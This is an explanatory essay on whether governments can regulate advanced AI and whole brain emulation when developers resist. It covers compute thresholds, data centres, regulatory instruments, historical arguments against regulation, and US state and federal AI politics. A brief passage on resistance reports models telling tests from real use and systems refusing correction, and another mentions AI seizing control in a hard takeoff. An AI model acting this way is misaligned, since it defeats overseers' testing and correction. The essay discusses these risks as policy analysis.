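# Whether governments can regulate advanced AI and whole brain emulation when developers resist

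## What would it mean to regulate AI and brain emulation against resistance?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, and the models now approaching that level. Whole brain emulation means a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave like it. AI is already a large industry, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Some writers hold that governments cannot regulate either technology once its developers, or the systems themselves, refuse oversight. Oversight is the power of an outside authority to inspect, correct or stop a project or system. Others reply that the work depends on companies, chips, laboratories and markets that states can reach, and that agreements between states can close the remaining gaps. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "regulate" can mean anything from requiring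 a published safety plan to ending a line of research.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. These companies use deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that data passes through layers of simple connected units, and that an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths, called the model's weights, are a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

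Developers first collect and filter text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on the data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which takes less computing and more labour, they refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. They then add the surrounding software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and deploy the system to customers or only to their own staff. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

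Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a figure that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* takes from the survey. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of recent years, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would need about 2.5 million seconds, or four weeks, to complete a run of that size. Lawmakers now use training compute as a threshold above which legal duties apply, though it has become a less exact guide to capability because developers gain so much from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used.

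That many chips need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing power capacity in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. By its count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record-holding sites are linked to a few very large companies: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. OpenAI has a site of similar size at Abilene in Texas. An authority that wants to stop a training run may have to deal with two companies, as at Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses.

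### What a brain emulation would be

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the idea of brain emulation its standard form. A laboratory would scan one brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would act much as the original had. An emulated person is a human mind run this way. Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that a complete record of the brain's parts, with the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, might be enough to build the model, and that the builders would not need to understand how the brain produces thought.

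They also distinguished emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain's state changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its inputs, and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

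To emulate a brain, researchers first record the activity of its neurons while the subject is alive. After the subject dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and photograph these under an electron microscope. Software traces the wiring in the images, and people correct its errors. The researchers then build a computer model from that wiring, fit it to the recorded activity and connect it to a real or virtual body. For humans, all this remains at the proof-of-concept stage, and the largest piece of human cortex mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre.

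Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Most work in academic laboratories. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also names E11 Bio, a non-profit that labels neurons with protein barcodes, and Google Research, which makes software for tracing them. Eon Systems, a small firm, claimed in March 2026 to have emulated a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body, but the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* disputes this. The firm eventually wants to simulate a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A Stanford group plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). However, a model trained to reproduce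 brain data is not necessarily an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

AI regulators face a few rich companies with very large facilities, while regulators of brain emulation would face a scattered research community that mostly uses the methods of ordinary neuroscience.

### The instruments

A state can regulate the use of a technology, its development, or both. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US Under Secretary for Science, insists on this distinction. He accepts that governments can regulate how employers, lenders or hospitals apply AI, since they already do, but doubts that they can regulate the training of ever more capable models. An argument that holds for regulating use may not hold for regulating development, or vice versa. The instruments below apply to both.

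| Instrument | What the authority does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Requires developers to publish or hand over safety plans, test results and incident reports | Honest records, or a way to check them |
| Testing | Examines a model for dangerous abilities or appoints someone to do so | Access to the model that the developer actually uses |
| Licensing | Forbids training or release without prior permission | Knowledge of who is training what |
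| Fines | Charges the developer for a breach | Assets or income within reach of its courts |
| Market ban | Bars a product from sale or use in its territory | Customers whom the developer would mind losing |
| Shutdown order | Commands a developer or data-centre owner to halt a project or switch off a system | A known location and a working off-switch |
| Criminal law | Prosecutes the people responsible | Suspects whom it can identify and arrest |
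| Treaty | Agrees common limits with other states | Partners that matter, and verification |

Verification means checking that a party does what it promised without relying on its word.

California began with disclosure, the least demanding kind of rule for developers. The state's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports. It also sets up channels for reporting critical incidents and protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. The law is written largely for companies that cooperate, and its text, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledges that collective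 safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

Koonin notes that a US executive order of June 2026 invited frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily. Licensing would go much further, and the order expressly states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, enforces its requirements with fines.

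### Five forms of resistance

Resistance covers any effort to avoid oversight, lawful or not. The earliest form is lobbying, in which a developer tries to prevent a rule, weaken it or have it repealed. This is ordinary politics in a democracy, and a government that gives way has lost a vote or an argument, which doesn't mean it lacks the power to govern.

Refusal begins once the rule exists. The developer stays where it is and says openly, or shows by its conduct, that it will not comply. The authority must then decide how far to go in enforcing the rule. The state's usual advantages are greatest against refusal because it knows who the developer is and where to find it.

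A developer can also move its staff, training runs or legal seat to a country without the rule. Koonin contrasts AI laboratories with banks, which cannot easily leave their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He argues that a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". A developer that open-sources its model may stay where it is, but once it has published the weights, making it an open-weight model, no order to the developer can recall the copies.

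Hiding the work differs from other forms of resistance because the authority does not know there is anything to pursue. A company might conceal a training run, withhold a bad test result, or keep its strongest model for internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders know especially little about models that companies use only internally. Companies may keep this information private for legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but the same secrecy helps a developer acting in bad faith avoid detection.

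The remaining form of resistance comes from the technology itself, because a system may not accept correction. The survey defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing less reliable even when the developer is entirely willing. Deterrence also works poorly, since a fine falls on the company and nothing suggests that the threat of prison would restrain a language model. By contrast, an emulated person who reacts as the original brain would have could fear punishment, bargain or demand a lawyer, and could also sincerely object to being switched off.

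### Four tests of whether a government can regulate

The claim that governments "cannot" regulate could mean that they cannot pass a rule, detect a breach, compel compliance, or keep the rule effective when other countries regulate differently. Assessing these separately is more useful, because a state may do well on some and badly on others.

Governments need political support to pass a rule and more support to keep it. Koonin thinks that support for restraining AI development will not last, because oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers stand to gain from better systems. This is a serious problem for a rule that would deny them those systems, but much less of a problem for one that only requires developers to publish what they know about the risks. California passed a rule of the second kind after a broader bill had failed.

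Koonin argues that AI development gives inspectors no physical traces comparable to the enrichment plants and test explosions of nuclear weapons programmes. From outside, training a moderately large model on rented computers looks like weather forecasting. But he overstates the problem for the largest projects. Epoch AI finds big data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and can estimate their power from the visible cooling equipment. This evidence does not reveal what the computers are doing, and a single site may serve many users and purposes at once. To find out, inspectors still need records, access or informants.

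To compel a developer, a state must be able to take away something the developer needs. A developer can send a model's weights abroad in seconds, but replacing the data centre that trained them takes much longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in a little under two years. A threat to leave is therefore more credible for a finished model than for the capacity to train the next one, at least where no suitable data centre is already available abroad. The developer must also be technically able to comply, since an order to switch off a system achieves nothing if the company can no longer do so.

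Even if every domestic developer obeys a rule, it can still fail in its purpose if the dangerous work continues in other countries. How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. A rule against biased hiring software protects local applicants whatever foreign employers do, but a domestic limit on the most capable models does not protect anyone from a model trained abroad and released worldwide.

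### Slowing, making safer and stopping

How much compliance a government needs depends on its goal. Slowing a technology requires the leaders to comply, but a few holdouts do not ruin the effort. Suppose the leading developers observe a pause and the best developer outside it is nine months behind. If the outsider keeps its pace, the frontier stands still for nine months and then advances at the outsider's speed. The delay might be somewhat longer, because weaker developers often learn from the leaders by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation alone cannot push past the best existing model. Still, the benefit is temporary and shrinks as the followers catch up. Koonin objects that slowing only Western laboratories hands the lead to less accountable developers.

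Making a technology safer depends less on full compliance. Each developer that tests its models, secures its weights and fixes faults reduces the risk from its own systems, whether or not its rivals do the same. But when a single careless developer could harm everyone, for example by releasing a model that helps novices make biological weapons, the conduct of the worst developer matters more than the average.

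Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology altogether. It requires nearly everyone to keep complying, because one group that finishes the work can undo everyone else's restraint, especially when the product is a file that anyone can copy. Nuclear weapons are far harder to build in secret, yet by Koonin's account non-proliferation only slowed their spread. He concludes that governments should try to shape AI development rather than prevent it, but he would still require laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. Someone can therefore believe that no state could stop AI and still favour compulsory oversight of the companies that build it.

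Slowing brain emulation might take little more than withdrawing research grants, because few people work on it. Stopping it for good would mean policing brain mapping and modelling that scientists also pursue for medical reasons. Governments would also have to resist the temptation of copyable brains, whose economic impact Sandberg and Bostrom expected could be immense. It is less clear what "safer" would mean for emulation than for AI, because the one at risk of harm might be the emulated person. A regulator would have to decide who may consent to a scan, how many copies may run and whether anyone may delete one. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop left ethics for later meetings, and Zanichelli and colleagues also set it aside.

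## Why do some writers think regulation must fail?

The case against regulating advanced AI is older than the industry. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected machines of superhuman intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030 and thought that no government could prevent it. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the matter only a paragraph. Over the next two decades other writers supplied reasons that he had left out. They included a law professor, two developers of open-source AI, and two contributors to the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. All of them wrote mainly about AI rather than brain emulation. None of them sets out the whole argument, but their texts fit together roughly like this:

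1. Advanced AI offers such large economic and military advantages that some developers or states will keep working on it whatever the law says.
2. Governments cannot find and stop all of them, because AI research is easy to hide.
3. Rules slow down the developers who obey them, so a project that ignores the rules can finish first.
4. States cannot agree on common limits, and enforce them, before somebody finishes.
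5. The first advanced AI will dominate whatever comes after it, so it matters greatly who builds it.

Conclusion: regulation cannot prevent dangerous AI, and it makes a reckless developer more likely to build it first.

Evidence can confirm or refute the premises about motives, detection, delay and treaties, which may be true in one decade and false in the next. The premise about dominance is also a factual claim, but it concerns a system nobody has built, so evidence bears on it only indirectly. The conclusion is that regulation will fail to prevent dangerous AI and will also make things worse. These two claims need separate support, because the first could be true without the second.

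### The pull of competitive advantage

Vinge thought that every advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantages, and that a society which forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He gave no example of a prohibition failing this way, and the only prohibitions he mentioned came from fiction. He also supposed that every government might be terrified of the technology, in which case the "somebody else" would have to be a government that broke its word or a private group that no government could catch. A strong incentive therefore makes the technology inevitable only if treaties or detection would fail.

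In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) doubted that scientists and engineers would stop working on AI. He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for giving up technologies that could lead to human-level AI. Joy suggested that scientists and engineers take an oath, modelled on that of doctors, against work that might displace humanity. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they did not share Joy's fears. He thought that governments, in the interest of national defence, would stop others from keeping the oath, and that companies would tempt them with money to break it. Even a scientist determined to keep it would struggle, he argued, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI.

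Most of these reasons are weaker objections to a law than to an oath, because a law with penalties does not depend on each scientist's agreement. But the difficulty of predicting which discoveries matter is a problem for both.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) made a more careful historical claim in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can handle the whole range of problems that people can.) They struggled to find an advanced economy that had responded to still speculative risks by slowing a technology that was vaguely defined, obviously profitable in the short term and useful in many industries. They accepted that governments had slowed nuclear power, but thought it a poor parallel because it is a single, well-defined industry with modest benefits and immediate risks. They had a stake in the answer because they were building an open-source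 AGI system, OpenCog.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputed the wider belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists human cloning, the genetic manipulation of humans, gene drives and nuclear energy among the technologies that societies have slowed or largely left alone. She observes that countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, even without explicitly agreeing not to. Her examples refute a universal law of the kind that Vinge proposed. They count less against Goertzel and Pitt's argument, because most of them concern a single sector or a clearly defined procedure. But very few technologies have been as broad as AI, and hardly anyone tried to halt electricity or computing over speculative risks, so the lack of successes is weak evidence that broad technologies cannot be held back.

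### Research in a garage

McGinnis considered AI much harder to police than nuclear weapons. A bomb draws on relatively few technologies, and building one takes infrastructure and money that few groups other than states have. Many routes could lead to human-level AI, and he thought that institutions no richer than colleges, or even people in a garage, could explore them. He doubted that international bodies could verify even a ban on nuclear weapons, so he dismissed a verified ban on AI. He expected a government to struggle to enforce such a ban even on its own residents.

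Kaushal and Nolan (2015), in Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more general reason to expect failure. They argued that regulation works best when an authority can identify the people it regulates and understand their work well enough to judge whether they comply. They thought AI developers looked almost the same as other technology firms and seemed to need only computers, electricity and engineers. They guessed that dozens of secret AI projects already existed, and expected foreign investors to keep funding projects that moved beyond the reach of American law. They gave no evidence for the number, though evidence about secret projects is hard to get.

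According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, Scherer (2015) argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI could still be open to regulation because governments and large corporations were playing a growing part in its development. According to IEET's *Is effective regulation of AI possible*, the same article also argues in detail that AI is exceptionally difficult to regulate, identifying eight specific problems that arise from the difficulty of defining AI, controlling it in advance and dealing with it after the event. Scherer nevertheless proposed a form of regulation.

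Frontier AI has since developed much as McGinnis expected, and a handful of companies now train the leading models in enormous data centres. Heavy electricity use has become one of the clearest signs of a large project, although Kaushal and Nolan listed electricity as an ordinary supply. Nobody now builds a leading model in a garage, but that could change if someone finds a cheaper route to advanced AI, and McGinnis limited his claim to the technology of his day. How far developers could scatter or disguise the hardware they need today is a separate question.

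Inspectors must also be able to tell which systems are advanced enough to ban. Goertzel and Pitt asked how intelligent a search engine, call-centre chatbot or house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. They reported that a workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI without reaching definitive conclusions. They also doubted that anyone could stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing a government-approved formula with a better learning algorithm.

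Compute thresholds avoid part of this difficulty because nobody has to judge how general a model's intelligence is. They indicate danger only roughly, but a court can apply a number more easily than a theory of intelligence.

### How much delay can the leader afford?

Kaushal and Nolan added that regulation could backfire even if it takes effect. Compliance takes time, so a team that avoids the rules can move faster than those that follow them. If the first AI to surpass human ability then dominates all others, the rules may have helped a careless team win instead of a careful one.

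Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose that a law-abiding leader needs 24 months to build an advanced system and a rule-breaker needs 30. If the rules add 20% to the leader's time, it finishes in 28.8 months and remains 1.2 months ahead. If they add 30%, it takes 31.2 months and finishes 1.2 months behind. More generally, let the leader need L months and the rival R months, and let b be the share that the rules add to the leader's time. The leader stays ahead as long as

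L(1 + b) < R, or b < R/L − 1.

If the leader needs 24 months and the rival needs 30, the limit is 25%. If the rival needed only 26 months, the limit would fall to about 8%, and if it needed 36, the limit would rise to 50%. The leader could therefore keep its lead under a law in one year but lose it under the same law in another. The argument depends on the size of the lead and the burden of the rules, but Kaushal and Nolan did not estimate either.

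The burden varies greatly between rules. Publishing a safety plan might take a few employees some weeks while training continues. A compulsory three-month inspection before training begins would add 12.5% to a 24-month project. The same inspection after training would delay the product but not change when the developer first had the system, and an owner might gain its decisive advantage from using the system privately.

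Breaking the rules also slows a developer down, because a secret project cannot advertise for staff, buy chips openly or sell early versions to pay for later ones. If secrecy adds 10% to the rule-breaker's 30 months, the rule-breaker needs 33, and rules can then add up to 37.5% to the leader's development time without letting the rule-breaker finish first. Anything that slows evasion, including stricter enforcement, therefore allows stricter rules. Kaushal and Nolan reached their pessimistic result partly because they assumed that avoidance would be easy.

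The calculation also treats the two projects as independent, which real competitors seldom are. A rule-breaker that relies on distillation or the leader's published methods slows down when the leader does, but one that steals the leader's weights eliminates the lead at once, however light the rules are.

The leader rarely knows how far behind its rivals are. In the late 1950s, American politicians called for more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union, when the Soviet Union was actually behind. A government that overestimates its rivals in AI may reject rules that its developers could follow and still easily keep their lead.

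Vinge thought that behavioural rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. This disadvantage could last as long as the machines compete, whereas a delay in development ends when the slower developer finishes. Whether safety reduces capability, and by how much, depends on how engineers make systems safe, and a safeguard that also makes a product more reliable may help to sell it.

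### Treaties against the clock

A treaty that bound everyone would remove the rule-breaker's advantage. Goertzel and Pitt considered whether states could agree on one before or after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a technical achievement that convinces politicians and the public that human-level AI is possible and fairly near. They named it after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race. Before such a moment, they argued, governments would not give up useful products over a distant danger, and if one country did slow down, others would speed up to profit from its absence. After it, they expected the rewards to be so obvious that even if some countries banned the work, others would continue, and the technology would develop much faster than diplomats could negotiate.

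A treaty would arrive in time only if states could negotiate it and bring it into force before development was complete. Goertzel and Pitt expected little time to remain because a breakthrough would already be under way. But if severe technical obstacles appeared after the Sputnik moment, they thought states might have time to build something like the treaty system for nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have been such a moment, although people can reasonably disagree about whether it made human-level AI look near. If it was, states have had almost four years to act. In that time the European Union adopted its AI Act, which binds 27 countries, but no treaty limits the training of advanced models. The failure so far therefore owes less to lack of time, and more to lack of agreement, than Goertzel and Pitt expected. Perry World House's *The Artificial General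 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify, although others have suggested that such a destabilising technology might make leaders cooperate more than usual.

Goertzel and Pitt also warned that a widely violated ban could be worse than none, because it would shift work from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations", where developers might care less about ethics. They conceded that even this ban would slow AGI development somewhat. Its value would then depend on whether the extra months, which people could use well or badly, outweighed the risk of less scrupulous developers building AGI.

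### Paying for safe AI instead

The critics of regulation still wanted governments to act. McGinnis proposed public support for "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. He did not think officials knew enough to write clear requirements for such a project, or even to define the finished product well enough to offer a prize for it. He preferred research grants modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, where expert panels choose between applications. Panels for AI would favour projects designed to advance the technology and include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. A friendly system with a head start in computing power could then help people guard against less friendly ones.

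Kaushal and Nolan also favoured public funding, along with voluntary standards that would save responsible teams time in choosing a safe design. They warned that the rewards would have to far exceed what good teams could earn elsewhere. They even considered a new version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, for a government that believed advanced AI was inevitable.

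*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys these proposals and many others, dividing them into actions by society, external constraints on AI systems, and designs that would make systems safe from within. The actions by society are to do nothing, integrate AI into existing institutions, regulate research, merge people with machines, or relinquish AGI research. The survey places McGinnis, Goertzel and Pitt under regulating research, although all three opposed such regulation. The same category includes Richard Posner, who wanted a federal board to review dangerous scientific projects and forbid those that put human survival at undue risk, and Grant Wilson, who proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern.

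Sotala and Yampolskiy explained that a government could use grants or review boards to help safety research advance faster than research that makes AI more powerful. They counted regulation among the most promising options for the medium term, but they didn't expect it soon because most academics at the time did not regard AGI as a serious threat. They also doubted that rules for AI applications would extend to basic research.

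McGinnis's reason for preferring grants is weaker than it looks. His panels would need experts to judge whether a project had adequate safeguards, and a government that can find those experts could also ask them to vet licence applications. He is partly right, because picking the best of twenty proposals is easier than setting a minimum standard for every developer. Funding and regulation can also support each other. If a grant cut the leader's development time from 24 months to 20 in the earlier example, rules could lengthen that time by up to 50% before a rival at 30 months caught up.

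### When some developers evade the rules

Governments collect most of the tax they are owed even though many people evade it. Whether a rule on AI works depends less on how many developers evade it than on what those developers can do. A hundred small groups might ignore every rule without coming near the frontier, while one evader with a huge data centre could overtake everyone. The argument that regulation must fail therefore holds only if at least one evader will be fast enough to win and its system will be more dangerous than the one the leader would have built.

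Sotala and Yampolskiy give the best reason for taking a few evaders seriously. They insist that any proposal must make most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, either safe or unable to do great harm. A permanent ban would certainly fail by that standard if a single capable developer escaped it, but grants would fail too, since some developers will decline the money or never apply. McGinnis could answer that a friendly AI with a head start would help contain the others, but a leading developer under regulation could use its head start in the same way.

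The harm an evader does also depends on the premise about dominance. Sotala and Yampolskiy define a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. In a "soft takeoff", AI becomes far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for them to keep intervening. If takeoff is hard, a lead of 1.2 months might decide the outcome. If it is soft, a rule-breaker that finishes first may still face rivals, courts and perhaps armies. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a soft takeoff is also dangerous, because many AGIs could compete and those least burdened by respect for human values might prevail.

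Even in a race with only one winner, rules can be worthwhile if they sometimes let the wrong developer win. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unregulated leader would certainly win and have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Rules reduce that chance to 10%, but with probability q they let a rule-breaker win instead, whose system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk under the rules is then 10% + 20% × q, which is lower than 20% as long as q is less than one half. If the rules only reduced the leader's risk to 18%, q would have to be less than one in six. Rules that cause long delays but add little safety are the worst kind, and critics have a good case against such badly designed regulation, but not against every rule that somebody might evade.

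### Impossible, costly or undesirable

The arguments often mix the claim that governments cannot regulate AI with claims that regulation would have too many drawbacks or would be wrong. McGinnis's claim that nobody could verify a worldwide ban is about what is possible. The speed argument is about the drawbacks of rules that governments might well enforce. McGinnis also believed that robots could make war less destructive, that AI could help governments foresee disasters, and that American military strength benefits the rest of the world. Those are reasons to oppose a ban even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

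*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI* makes both kinds of objection when it calls global regulatory control "both unwise and extremely unlikely to work", though it accepts that treaties, accords and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI. The two parts of this claim need different evidence. Satellite pictures of a data centre may help to show that a government could find a large project, but not whether the world would be better off without it. People who think a ban would be wrong may also be too quick to accept that it is impossible, because they then have less need to defend their view that it is wrong. Supporters of a ban can make the opposite mistake and underestimate how hard it would be to enforce.

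Only Vinge argued that advanced AI was inevitable if it was possible, and even he thought that people could influence how it arrived, for instance by developing tools that extend human intelligence. McGinnis confined his claim about prohibitions to current technology and geopolitics. Kaushal and Nolan said that regulation might have harmful effects. Goertzel and Pitt called an explicit ban very unlikely, which is mainly a prediction about what governments will choose to do. The European Union, China, Japan and South Korea have since passed laws or binding rules on AI, and China did so while competing with the United States. Competition evidently does not prevent all regulation of AI. However, none of these measures was meant to halt the development of more capable models, so they do not test the harder claim about relinquishment.

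## Can developers stop rules from being passed?

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so their political influence matters most there. Since 2024 they have helped defeat or soften several measures. But they have not stopped the states from legislating, and by the end of 2026 they disagreed about which rules to resist.

### What survived in the state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that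 it regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, a narrower disclosure law without the mandatory audits or shutdown requirement.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought much of it into line with SB 53. The final law left out an earlier ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to make the developers of the largest models more open and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By then the industry's position had shifted. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes the Illinois law as relatively strong, and reports that Anthropic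 supports it and that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on it.

All three laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. One can also read the laws as a list of what developers were willing to accept. Both readings may be correct, since legislators who know little about a technology have good reason to ask for information first, and companies find that request the easiest to grant. But the governors of California and New York both blocked proposed powers to keep dangerous models off the market.

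Colorado weakened an AI law it had already passed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law the same year, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

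### The campaign for a single federal rule

Companies that fail to stop a bill in one state must still fight bills in others. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Much of the industry has therefore asked Congress for preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. The usual argument is that no company can follow fifty different sets of rules. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, which leaves about $39 billion in other savings. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the $600 billion total rests on the association's own assumptions.

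The boldest attempt to block AI rules was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans put it into a 2025 budget bill without any federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, despite support from industry and the White House. Three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson, had led the opposition. House Republicans then considered adding a moratorium to that year's defence bill but backed away, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*.

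President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework also opposed any new federal body with power to write general AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, proposed a statement that existing federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the commission can legally override a state law. The administration can still sue and withhold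 money, and Colorado's retreat suggests that a lawsuit may lead a state to change its law before any verdict.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft bill would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors in every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the floor set by state law into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under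 a ceiling, a state that discovered a new danger could not act on it until Congress did.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the main safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors' own summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. According to the same commentary, the bill kept a confidential channel for reporting incidents but dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for using the channel.

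Trahan reversed the most controversial part in November. Her revised outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act does and override only weaker ones. She also added disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The industry had spent a year and a half asking the federal government to remove the states' rules. With Trahan's changes, the leading House bill would instead add federal rules and leave the stronger state rules in place.

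### Voluntary promises in Washington

The White House was more receptive to developers than the states were. In May 2026 it dropped a planned executive order on advanced AI after the industry objected. At the start of June, Trump signed a milder order in private and without notice. This is the voluntary order that Koonin describes, and it proposes a 30-day government review before each release. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a company that ignores this framework faces no legally enforceable penalty and risks only its reputation.

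Even so, many companies were disappointed. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the order had not achieved what they hoped for and that states were getting ahead of federal preemption. The same week, OpenAI published its own federal plan, which recommended mandatory review of models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took the plan to congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan provision by provision. OpenAI was publicly asking for a stricter federal rule than the president had been willing to impose, though it also wanted one national framework in exchange.

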